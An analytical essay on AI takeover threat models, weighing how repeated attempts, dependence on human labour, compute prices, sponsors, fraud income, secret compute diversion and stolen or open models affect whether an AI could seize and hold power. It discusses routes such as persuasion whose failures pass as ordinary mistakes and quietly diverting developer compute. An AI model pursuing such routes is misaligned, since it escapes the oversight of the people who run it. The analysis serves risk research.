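Paying for more copies to check each decision can improve reliability to some extent. Suppose that a plan involves 100 decisions, that a copy gets each one wrong 1% of the time, and that any mistake ruins the plan. One copy working alone succeeds 37% of the time. If three copies vote on every decision and their mistakes are independent, the success rate rises to 97%. But if half of each copy's mistakes are shared by all the copies, it rises only to about 60%, and adding more copies hardly helps. Repeated attempts by the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so 60% may be closer to the truth.

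Fixing other weaknesses may require a better model. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, said in January 2026 that AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Cotra thought this explained why they did worse on long, open-ended projects even though they surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks. Taking over a government would be a long, open-ended project.

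Not every failure would end an attempt, however. Let s be the chance that one try succeeds and d the chance that a failed try leads people to stop the AI for good. If the AI can keep trying and the tries are independent, its chance of eventual success is

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)

| Chance that a failure ends the attempt | Eventual success if each try has a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
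| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 84% |

An open military attack would be near the top of this table. Persuasion could be near the bottom, because bad advice from an AI looks much like an ordinary mistake, and a politician who ignores it has little reason to shut the AI down. Karnofsky also imagines scattered incidents in which AIs cause trouble and the world goes on using them. Unreliability therefore limits persuasion less than it limits an open attack, and persuasion is the kind of attempt that needs the fewest instances. But an AI that fails because it lacks some ability will keep failing however often it tries.

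### Keeping power afterwards

An AI that has removed human control still depends on the physical world. AI Impacts points out that people run the power plants, make the replacement parts, and carry out many steps in one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. GPUs last only about five to seven years. If nobody made new ones, an AI that had seized every data center in the world would gradually lose its computing power as the old ones failed.

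Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for a population of AI systems, with all its machines and factories, that could keep making copies of itself even if every person died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, debate when such AI might exist. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives a median of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20.

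Much of the disagreement between Lee and Cotra is about robots. Lee argues that current robots lack the dexterity and durability of the human body. Even if machines did 99% of the work, someone would have to do the rest on site, for example at a particular mine in Chile. He also doubts that AI would have all the practical knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AI will learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. She also thinks AI might find a way to do without humanoid robots.

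Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes the work of tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track how that number falls. Once the number reaches thousands or hundreds, an AI could sustain itself with the help of a small group who joined it willingly or under threat.

Directing tens of millions of people in detail would take a lot of computing. Lee accepts that people wearing cameras and earpieces could, in theory, carry out an AI's instructions, though he hopes they would refuse. Giving each of 10 million full-time workers a dedicated instance during working hours would take about 2.4 million instances running around the clock. That is more than all the world's new chips could run if each instance used 100 times as much computation as a current model.

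But rulers do not normally direct every worker. When a government changes, miners, engineers and managers keep working for their wages. A few instances that controlled the top of existing institutions might leave most of this work to the people already doing it. They could also hand routine supervision to cheaper models, as Sable does with its smaller version, so a takeover that needed many instances might not need many expensive ones. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. This would last only while enough people cooperated, and a strike by power plant workers could threaten an AI far more than it would threaten a human government.

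Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI to rely on human infrastructure until it has built something better. Byrnes thinks that, with very little preparation, AI could wipe out humanity and then rebuild what it needed, partly because he expects there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level instances. His view depends on AI needing very little computing power, so it does not support the claim that a few expensive instances could do the same.

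An AI's need for labor limits the kinds of takeover that could happen before mass job loss. To survive without people, an AI would need machines that could do nearly all the work of mining, manufacturing and power generation. If companies built those machines before the takeover, many workers would already have lost their jobs. If the AI built them after taking control, it would need human labor in the meantime. A takeover by a few expensive instances would therefore have to leave most people at work, at least for the first few years.

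## Estimating what an attempt would cost and who would pay

Suppose an attempt needs ten instances of Kokotajlo's most expensive AI, which costs a million dollars a day, and they run nonstop for 180 days. The bill is

N × h × T = 10 × $41,667 × 4,320 hours ≈ $1.8 billion

Nobody knows whether ten would be enough, so the table gives the cost of 180 days for other numbers of instances and other prices:

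| Instances | $50 an hour | $1,000 an hour | $10,000 an hour | $1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.2 million | $43 million | $432 million | $1.8 billion |
| 1,000 | $216 million | $4.3 billion | $43 billion | $180 billion |
| 100,000 | $22 billion | $432 billion | $4.3 trillion | $18 trillion |

If each instance cost a million dollars a day, a thousand instances would cost more per day than China spends on its military. The most expensive AI is affordable only for an attempt that needs very few instances.

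The cost also depends on how long the instances run. Ten instances running for three years would cost about $11 billion if the price stayed the same. Using them only for two hours of advice a day would cost about $150 million over 180 days, provided the chips did other useful work the rest of the time.

These sums cover only the computing needed to run the AI. Training it would cost extra, and so would any people and equipment the plan required.

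### Who could afford $1.8 billion

Anthropic has published the most detailed recent figures, as part of its stock market listing. Its largest operating expense is compute, the computing power it uses to train and run models. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) puts this at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or $22.4 billion a year at the same rate. Compute and infrastructure together came to $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI is on course to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), but that figure covers all its costs, not just compute.

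The military budgets below are for 2025 and come from SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm.

| Budget | Amount | $1.8 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | 20% |
| Anthropic's compute for a year, at the second-quarter rate | $22.4 billion | 8% |
| OpenAI's expected cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | 4% |
| US military | $954 billion | 0.2% |
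| Chinese military (estimate) | $336 billion | 0.5% |
| South African military | $3.2 billion | 56% |
| Nigerian military | $2.1 billion | 86% |
| Military of the Democratic Republic of the Congo | $1.2 billion | 150% |

The United States spends $1.8 billion on its military in less than 17 hours. The 40 largest military spenders each had a budget of at least $6.4 billion, so dozens of governments could probably afford that amount. The poorest states would have to give up most of their armed forces to pay for it.

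A buyer also has to find the chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. Ten instances at a million dollars a day each would need about $0.9 billion a quarter, less than a fifth of that. The market can therefore supply this much at fairly short notice, at least to a large and trusted customer. Anthropic says short-term compute costs "significantly more" than compute bought under multi-year deals. Even if the premium doubled the bill to $3.6 billion, a rich state could easily pay it.

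### An AI on its developer's computers

A developer pays for the chips its AI runs on because it wants the AI's work. An AI with aims of its own might pursue them during the same computing time without having to pay for it. The price of computing would then limit only how many instances the developer runs and for how long.

This limit would be tight for a very expensive AI. Anthropic's entire spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would have covered only about 50 instances running throughout that period at a million dollars a day each. Ten instances would have used a fifth of that spending, or about $1.8 billion. By Forlini's account, the company earned a little over two dollars in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. At that ratio, setting aside $1.8 billion of compute would cost it about $3.7 billion in sales. A developer would give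 up that much only for work it valued very highly, such as research on its next model, and would probably watch the results closely.

A high price also makes it harder for an AI to divert computing power in secret. If an AI could use 1% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure unnoticed for half a year, that share would be worth about $89 million. This is enough to run about 410 instances at $50 an hour, two at $10,000 an hour, or half of one at a million dollars a day. But an AI whose job is to advise the company's leaders might not need to divert anything, because it can try to influence them during its ordinary work.

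Developers already keep some of their best models to themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used "Model 2", a model it had no plans to release, for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, and Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos had been earlier in the year.

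By November, the internal models seem to have been much further ahead. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can release them safely. Some people want to keep future frontier models internal, while others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it may hold back even if that hurts the company.

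This resembles the situation in the argument from price, because very capable AI exists and employers can't buy it. But the employees object to releasing it because of safety, not price. A model could be cheap enough to undercut most workers and still replace nobody outside the company, because only the company has access to it. If such an AI attempted a takeover, we could infer little about what it cost to run from the absence of job losses beforehand.

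Keeping a model internal might not protect jobs for long. Mills describes a proposal in which AI companies would keep their most capable models internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. An employer could still replace workers with one of these products if it cost less.

### A sponsor who wants power

A government or political faction might pay for an AI because it wants an advantage over its opponents. It would then have no reason to compare the AI's price with wages. If V is the value it places on winning and Δp is how much the AI would raise its chance of winning, it would gain by paying as long as

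N × h × T ≤ Δp × V

Suppose a government thinks winning a conflict would be worth $500 billion, and that ten instances would raise its chance of winning by two percentage points. It should be willing to pay up to $10 billion, more than five times the cost in the example, even if the AI saves it no labor.

Governments often spend this much for strategic reasons. The United States allocated $13.9 billion to a single class of attack submarine in 2025, according to SIPRI. Between 2022 and 2025, it also gave its defense department an extra $127 billion outside the normal budget for support related to Ukraine. Some governments could also hide the cost. Russia put about 79% of its 2025 National Defence budget into a category whose contents are classified.

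A political faction has far less money than a state, but it may need only one adviser. In Kokotajlo's example, one adviser costs $365 million a year, which a few rich backers could pay. A company might spend that much by mistake. An AI consultant said that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ten instances at a million dollars a day each would have cost $300 million in that month. The story is secondhand and the company is unnamed, but it suggests that companies don't always notice very large AI spending in time to stop it.

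Funding an AI isn't enough to cause a takeover in the sense used here. If the AI obeys its sponsor and the sponsor seizes power, people are still in control. In an AI takeover, the AI uses the sponsor's money and influence for its own ends, so the sponsor must either trust it wrongly or knowingly take the risk. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A government that believed this might refuse to fund such an AI even if it could easily afford to, or it might decide that letting a rival have the only one was worse.

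### An AI that has to pay its own way

An AI outside its developer's control would have to rent or take the hardware it runs on. If it rents hardware and pays for it with honest work, the cost of running it matters much as it does for an employer.

Suppose an instance costs h dollars an hour to run and does s hours' worth of human work in each hour that it works for customers. It spends a share u of its time on that work and the rest on its own plans. If customers pay m dollars for each hour's worth of human work, the instance can support itself when

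u × s × m ≥ h

The cost of an hour's worth of human work is c = h ÷ s, so this is the same as c ≤ u × m. But customers, like any employer, will pay at most (1 − r) × w, which is a worker's hourly cost less the cost of checking. The condition becomes

c ≤ u × (1 − r) × w

This is the employer's condition with the extra factor u. If an employer would pay up to $40 an hour, an AI that spends half its time on its own plans could cover its costs only if it costs $20 an hour or less to run. An AI that funds itself through ordinary work therefore has to be cheaper than wage parity requires.

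The AI would need only a few customers, however, and could look for the best-paid work. Ten instances that work at human speed and cost $1,000 an hour each need about $88 million a year. If they could solve engineering problems for which companies pay several thousand dollars an hour, they could support themselves long before AI was cheap enough to replace most workers. Honest work would therefore support the AI only if it cost no more than human workers in at least some jobs.

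Competition would make this harder. The AI's former developer could sell the same work and would probably have lower costs, because it can sign multi-year chip deals while a runaway copy might have to rent at short notice. Prices are already under pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

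An expensive AI could also cover its running costs by selling the work of cheaper models. If each cheap instance worked at human speed, cost $3.60 an hour, and sold its work for $50 an hour, it would make a profit of $46.40 an hour. About 216 of them working continuously could then support one instance that costs $10,000 an hour. If other sellers later pushed the price of the work down to $5 an hour, the profit would fall to $1.40 and the AI would need more than 7,000 cheap instances.

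If an AI stole the money for an attempt, its income wouldn't depend on what employers would pay for its work. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considered AI agents that escape human control, earn money and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR saw no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale. It estimated that capturing 5% of the proceeds of one existing kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate is two years old, and both AI and fraud defenses have changed since.

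The same income would support very different numbers of instances, depending on the price. Take $300 million a year:

| Cost of one instance | Cost of running it for a year | Instances that $300 million supports |
|---|---|---|
| $50 an hour | $438,000 | about 680 |
| $10,000 an hour | $88 million | 3 |
| $1 million a day | $365 million | fewer than 1 |

Even large-scale fraud would not pay for running one of Kokotajlo's million-dollar-a-day AIs. An AI could avoid the bill by taking over other people's computers, but the owners would lose a million dollars' worth of computing a day for each instance and would probably notice. Governments and cloud companies could also try to cut such AIs off from most of the chip supply, and would have more reason to do so once they knew of one. A high running cost is therefore a much greater obstacle for an AI acting alone than for one backed by a developer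 or government.

### Stolen and freely available models

Someone who steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. In his report on inference scaling, Ord considers a scenario in which developers stop increasing the computation used for training and instead use 100 times more whenever a model runs. Stealing the model would then be much less useful to anyone running it at scale, because running costs would make up most of the total. But it could still be very useful to someone who wanted excellent results on a few tasks. Ord adds that inference scaling could increase this kind of misuse, because more models could perform well enough if the thief spent enough on each task.

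The more a thief runs a stolen model, the smaller the share of the total training and running cost the theft saves. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1,000 an hour to run. Running ten instances for 180 days costs $43 million, so stealing the model saves about 96% of the total. Replacing a million workers costs $2 trillion a year, so a company that stole the model to do this would save only 0.05%. If the ten instances instead cost $1 million a day each, the thief would save about 36%. Expensive inference therefore protects more against mass use of a stolen model than against a small takeover attempt.

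Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that recent open-weight models do about as well on tests of hacking ability as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. If open models kept up as well in other areas, many more people, including defenders, could run a takeover-capable AI within a year of its first appearance, and the price of inference would be one of the few remaining limits on who did.

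### The price of one component

Hacking is one ability that an AI might use in a takeover attempt, and Epoch AI has measured the cost of one kind. In a test that Stewart describes, an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 tried to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, starting from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model worked without human help in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with no internet connection, and succeeded against all six versions for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome browser, though it thinks better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

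The test gives the price of one step under favorable conditions. Nobody was defending the browsers, and the model didn't have to avoid detection or do anything with the access it gained. At $1,000 each, $1.8 billion would buy 1.8 million such attacks, but the AI would still need to win political support, hold on to its computing power and keep the economy running. If it can't do one of those things at any price, lowering the cost of the others doesn't help.

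The $1,000 cost also fits poorly with the idea that dangerous abilities are too expensive for ordinary use. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for a software engineer, $1,000 would buy about eight hours of work. Epoch AI notes that such attacks used to take considerable time and expertise, so AI may already cost less than a person for this task. But GLM 5.3 was not the first model with advanced hacking abilities, so its price doesn't show how much those abilities cost when they were new.

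## Estimating how long a new capability stays too expensive for ordinary work

Whether a new capability starts out expensive depends partly on how the developer achieved it. Ord distinguishes between using more computation to train a model and letting a model use more computation on each task.

Training is a one-time cost that the developer can spread over every later use. If training alone produced human-level AI, running it might cost much less than human labor, and the developer could sell its work at a large profit from the first day. With inference scaling, customers pay for extra computation every time they use the AI, and each tenfold increase in that computation can make a use up to ten times more expensive. Ord therefore thinks human-level AI may initially cost more than the equivalent human labor.

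Human-level AI could cost much more to run if developers reach it through more inference rather than more training. For a rough calculation, suppose AI does an hour's worth of human work for $3.60, as in METR's records, and that reaching human level takes 100 times more training computation. By Davidson's reasoning, the new model would be about ten times larger, so an hour's worth of work would cost about $36. Suppose instead that the same improvement comes from inference, and that ten times more inference is worth three to ten times more training, as in the research Ord cites. Each task would then need between 100 and about 15,600 times more computation, and an hour's worth of work would cost between $360 and about $56,000. Gains from inference often level off long before a factor of 15,600, so the top of that range may be unattainable.

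AI has already been that expensive in at least one test. According to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If a person needed ten minutes for each puzzle, o3 cost $18,000 to do an hour of human work, well above Kokotajlo's $10,000.

AI is unlikely to reach human level at everything at once. Ord suggests asking, for each job, whether AI costs more or less than people earn when it first does the job better than they do. The answer will probably vary by job, because inference scaling helps most with work that is easy to check or takes many steps. A user might use 1,000 times more computation on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple one.

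Ord has also argued that training and inference are hard to separate. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He thinks it improves models mainly by helping them make good use of longer outputs, so customers pay more even when the progress came from training. He estimated from an OpenAI chart that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

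In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that more inference often seems to be the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. It gave the 10,000 figure little weight because the chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and because developers have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since then. Its larger objection was that a high price at launch may not last.

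### From a price to a waiting time

If the cost of a capability starts at c₀ dollars an hour and falls by a factor of d each year, it is c₀ ÷ d^t after t years. Setting this equal to the wage w gives the length of the wait:

t = ln(c₀ ÷ w) ÷ ln(d)

For a worker who costs $50 an hour, the wait in years is:

| Starting cost per hour | Price falls fivefold a year | Tenfold | Thirteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
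| $100 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $1,000 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| $10,000 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| $41,667 (a million dollars a day) | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

If prices fall tenfold a year, a tenfold error in the starting cost changes the estimate by only one year. A tenfold difference in wages has the same effect. An AI that starts at $10,000 an hour would undercut a $200-an-hour specialist after 1.7 years and a $20-an-hour clerk after 2.7 years.

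The wait is longer if people have to check the AI's work. In the earlier example, 48 minutes of checking for each hour's worth of work lowered the most an employer would pay for the AI from $50 to $10. If the AI's cost falls tenfold each year, that lengthens the wait from 2.3 years to three.

### How fast prices have fallen

Gundlach and colleagues combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), AIME (a mathematics competition), and SWE-bench Verified (real software problems to fix). They multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running each test. They then excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and used a regression to estimate how fast the cost of a given score was falling.

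| Benchmark | Yearly price decline | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold decline per year. Of the three tests, the software test is the closest to paid work, but its estimate is based on only 13 data points and is consistent with no decline.

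Open-weight models help isolate how much of the decline came from better algorithms, because competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Among these models, the cost of achieving a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves roughly a threefold yearly improvement from algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and more efficient model designs. Developers of closed models also seem to have cut their profit margins as competition grew.

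A longer record, covering three years, shows a faster decline in price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI study that tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. The annual decline was 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

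These prices fell 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily over those two years and then stays the same, an AI that starts at $10,000 an hour reaches $50 an hour in about 1.7 years. One that starts at a million dollars a day takes about 2.6 years, the same as at a constant 13-fold annual decline.

Roodman and Bye think the early drop may occur because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the drop is in the developer's profit rather than the cost of running the model. That premium would delay the replacement of workers without raising the developer's own cost of using the AI.

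An economist's price index, published in November in *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), shows a much slower decline. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks, to measure how the price per token changes for models of equal capability. The index fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and did not fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. If prices fell by 40% a year, an AI that started at $10,000 an hour would take about ten years to reach $50.

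Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. The other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is closer to what a cost-conscious employer would buy. A price per token also leaves out the savings when a newer model needs fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it had fallen. Those results covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data, so Zhu says they cannot test the 13-fold estimate.

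Zhu also found a problem that could affect every study based on benchmarks. Six of the nine benchmarks in one test showed a pattern expected if their questions had leaked into the training data of newer models. A cheap model trained on the questions can match an expensive model's score without matching its ability. Leaving out those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, but the estimated price decline was much slower under two of the three statistical methods.

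Epoch AI raised a similar concern in its reply to Ord. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle on other tasks. Models below a certain size may also be unable to be good general agents, however they are trained. Takeover-capable AI would presumably need broad and reliable abilities, so its price might fall more slowly than the price of achieving a given benchmark score.

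Subsidies could distort the figures too. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's post, pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so prices may have fallen partly because companies are charging less than their costs. Employers would still benefit while the subsidies lasted, but prices could rise afterwards.

A reasonable estimate is that the cost of a given AI capability falls five- to tenfold a year for well-defined tasks, and a 13-fold fall is plausible for narrow ones. There is little evidence for whole jobs, where the cost may well fall less than fivefold a year.

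### What happened to the price of two test scores

The fastest cost decline that Roodman and Bye describe was on GPQA Diamond. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released on January 31, 2025, could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. The cost fell roughly 80-fold per year. At that rate, the cost of AI would fall from $10,000 an hour to $50 an hour in a little over 14 months.

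Costs fell much more slowly in a case from research-level mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, about fivefold a year, the cost of AI would take more than three years to fall from $10,000 an hour to $50.

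Several changes lower the cost of an existing capability. A smaller model can learn to do what a larger one did, better software can produce each token with less computation, and newer chips do more computation per dollar. Developers can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between two versions of its Claude Sonnet model. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can build a working copy of a complex website for $50,000. If prices fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

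Prices may also fall in sudden steps. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when developers introduced important new models. Posted prices for existing models hardly changed in the months with the largest drops. A capability could therefore become affordable from one month to the next, leaving employers little time to prepare.

### Why the best AI keeps getting more expensive

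The price of any given benchmark score falls quickly, but the cost of getting the best available score has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top model on each of their three benchmarks grew 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once if the computation needed for a new record grows faster than the price of computation falls. Suppose computation for AI becomes ten times cheaper, but the next small improvement takes 100 times more of it. Last year's score now costs a tenth of what it did, while the new record costs ten times what the old one did when it was set.

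Each benchmark contains the same questions from year to year, so larger tasks can't explain this rise, though they might explain the growth in companies' AI bills. Developers got part of the improvement by spending more on each question. On GPQA Diamond, progress among the most cost-effective models was about half as fast once the researchers held cost constant. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software, where reinforcement learning may have improved models without directly raising the cost of running them.

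If this continues, each new capability will start at a higher price than the one before and take longer to become affordable. Suppose opening prices rise threefold a year, and each capability's price then falls tenfold a year. A capability released one year later would take about six months longer after its release to reach any given price. If opening prices rose 18-fold a year, it would take about 15 months longer. The frontier trend supports Ord's view that opening prices can rise even while AI in general gets cheaper. It doesn't show that the best AI is about to cost more than people, because the tests behind it mostly cost far less than hiring an expert.

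### Who would pay more than the wage

An AI that costs more than a person would still have customers, because some of them care about more than the cost of labor. A company might pay extra to get a result sooner. If finishing a day earlier is worth v dollars, the AI saves D days, and a person would need H hours for the task, the most the company should pay per hour of human-equivalent work is

w + v × D ÷ H

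Suppose an engineer who costs $50 an hour needs a 40-hour week to finish a task. AI finishes it four days sooner, and each day of delay costs the company $10,000. The company could then pay up to $50 + $10,000 × 4 ÷ 40, or $1,050, for each hour of the engineer's work that AI replaces. Delays are often this expensive in security work. A software company that knows of a serious flaw may lose far more from an attack than it would spend on fixing the flaw quickly.

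For some tasks, there is no wage to compare with the cost of AI, because no person can do them. A mathematician's salary, for example, is a poor guide to what somebody would pay for a proof that mathematicians have failed to find. The buyer has to consider the value of the result, which could be billions of dollars for a new drug or a major scientific discovery. AI could be worth using for such work at $10,000 an hour without replacing any workers.

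AI developers have both reasons to pay. Stewart puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $40 billion in October 2026. If a better model raised that by 10%, having it a week earlier would bring in about $77 million more. That would pay for 7,700 hours of AI work at $10,000 an hour, or about 46 instances running nonstop for a week.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, valued at the prices outside customers pay. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

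| Researcher at OpenAI | AI use per day | Compared with an engineer at $120 an hour for eight hours ($960) |
|---|---|---|
| Median, August | $600 | 0.6 times |
| 90th percentile, August | $7,000 | 7 times |
| Heaviest users, November | $23,000 | 24 times |

A large total AI bill doesn't mean a high price per task, at OpenAI or at other companies. Across OpenAI's research organization, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the figure as three days of research output. OpenAI also runs its own models for less than the listed prices.

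The figures show that an AI developer will spend many times a researcher's pay on AI to help that researcher. Running one instance nonstop at $10,000 an hour would cost $240,000 a day, about ten times the daily cost of the heaviest users' AI use now. It no longer seems absurd for a developer to spend that much on a system that could do what its best researchers can't.

Use has also been growing extremely fast. Emberson estimates the recent growth from the same kind of figures in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If that pace continued for a year, the median researcher's use would rise from $600 to about $2.5 million a day, so growth will have to slow. But a few more doublings would still take the heaviest users past $240,000 a day.

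### Using expensive AI to make AI cheaper

Unlike other work that justifies a high price, AI research can lower the price of AI itself. A developer can use an expensive system to find better algorithms or to produce training examples for a cheaper model. Ord calls using heavy computation to produce training data "inference-during-training", and cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on the output of many runs of o1. At $10,000 an hour, $100 million would buy 10,000 hours of an expensive AI's work as training data. The developer would pay this once, and every later customer would benefit from the cheaper model.

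Ord thinks AI could advance much faster if developers can repeat this process, using each improved model to train the next. Outsiders might also know less about the best systems, because developers would do the most expensive computation internally.

There is already some evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR, with access to internal data, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR attributes most of the speedup to AI helping with the research. The estimate is about capabilities, so it doesn't show that prices are falling twice as fast.

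Even if price-cutting research doubled in speed, the wait would probably not halve, because chips would not improve twice as fast. Algorithms contributed about 3.2-fold of the 5.3-fold yearly price decline for GPQA Diamond. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would raise that contribution to 3.2 × 3.2, or about 10-fold, and the total decline to about 17-fold a year. The wait for the price to fall from $10,000 an hour to $50 would then shrink from 3.2 years to 1.9.

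Research has other bottlenecks too, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for agent use suggest. In the six months before September, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and experiments still need scarce chips. Udinmwen reports that by November, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. More efficient inference software is one of the main ways to lower the price of inference, so this weakness may limit how quickly agents can make themselves cheaper.

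The developer also benefits first from faster research. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to new models and large budgets for running them could reinforce each other. A developer can use a model before releasing it, pays only what it costs to run, and can apply the results to its next model. A rival that has to wait for the release, or pay the listed price, starts later and gets less work for its money.

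Even if employers can afford a new capability sooner, they may still be just as far behind the best AI. If a capability starts at $10,000 an hour and takes 2.3 years to reach $50, its developer could use it during that time to build something better. Faster research might cut the wait to one year, but the developer would also make more progress in that year. The system employers could then afford would still be far behind the developer's newest one.

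The same period could also help people prepare. Ord points out that policymakers could see demonstrations of human-level AI, and safety researchers could study it, before it had transformed society. A high price would limit how many researchers could take part, but the developer or a government could pay for their access. This depends on the developer telling outsiders what it has built.

Slowing work on the most capable models could also help by giving prices time to fall. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to set mandatory safety rules. In August, OpenAI had tightened security around its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence of critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, and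 increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. If a longer slowdown also shifted computing power to other models, and developers used it to make existing abilities cheaper, employers could adopt more of those abilities before the next major advance.

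## Putting the two thresholds on one timeline

The timeline starts on the day somebody first runs an AI capable of a takeover. Nobody knows what that AI will cost to run, so the table uses three starting prices. One dollar an hour is in the range of today's cheaper models, $1,000 is what heavy inference scaling might cost, and $40,000 is close to Kokotajlo's figure of a million dollars a day. The waits in the table assume that prices fall tenfold a year and that a worker costs $50 an hour.

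| Opening price per hour | Wait until the price matches the wage | Ten instances running nonstop for a year | What else would delay displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | None | $88,000 | Reorganizing work, checking results, regulation, and developers keeping the model to themselves |
| $1,000 | 1.3 years | $88 million | All of these, plus a chip shortage that could keep the price up for some months longer |
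| $40,000 | 2.9 years | $3.5 billion | All of these, though companies could do some of the reorganizing during the wait |

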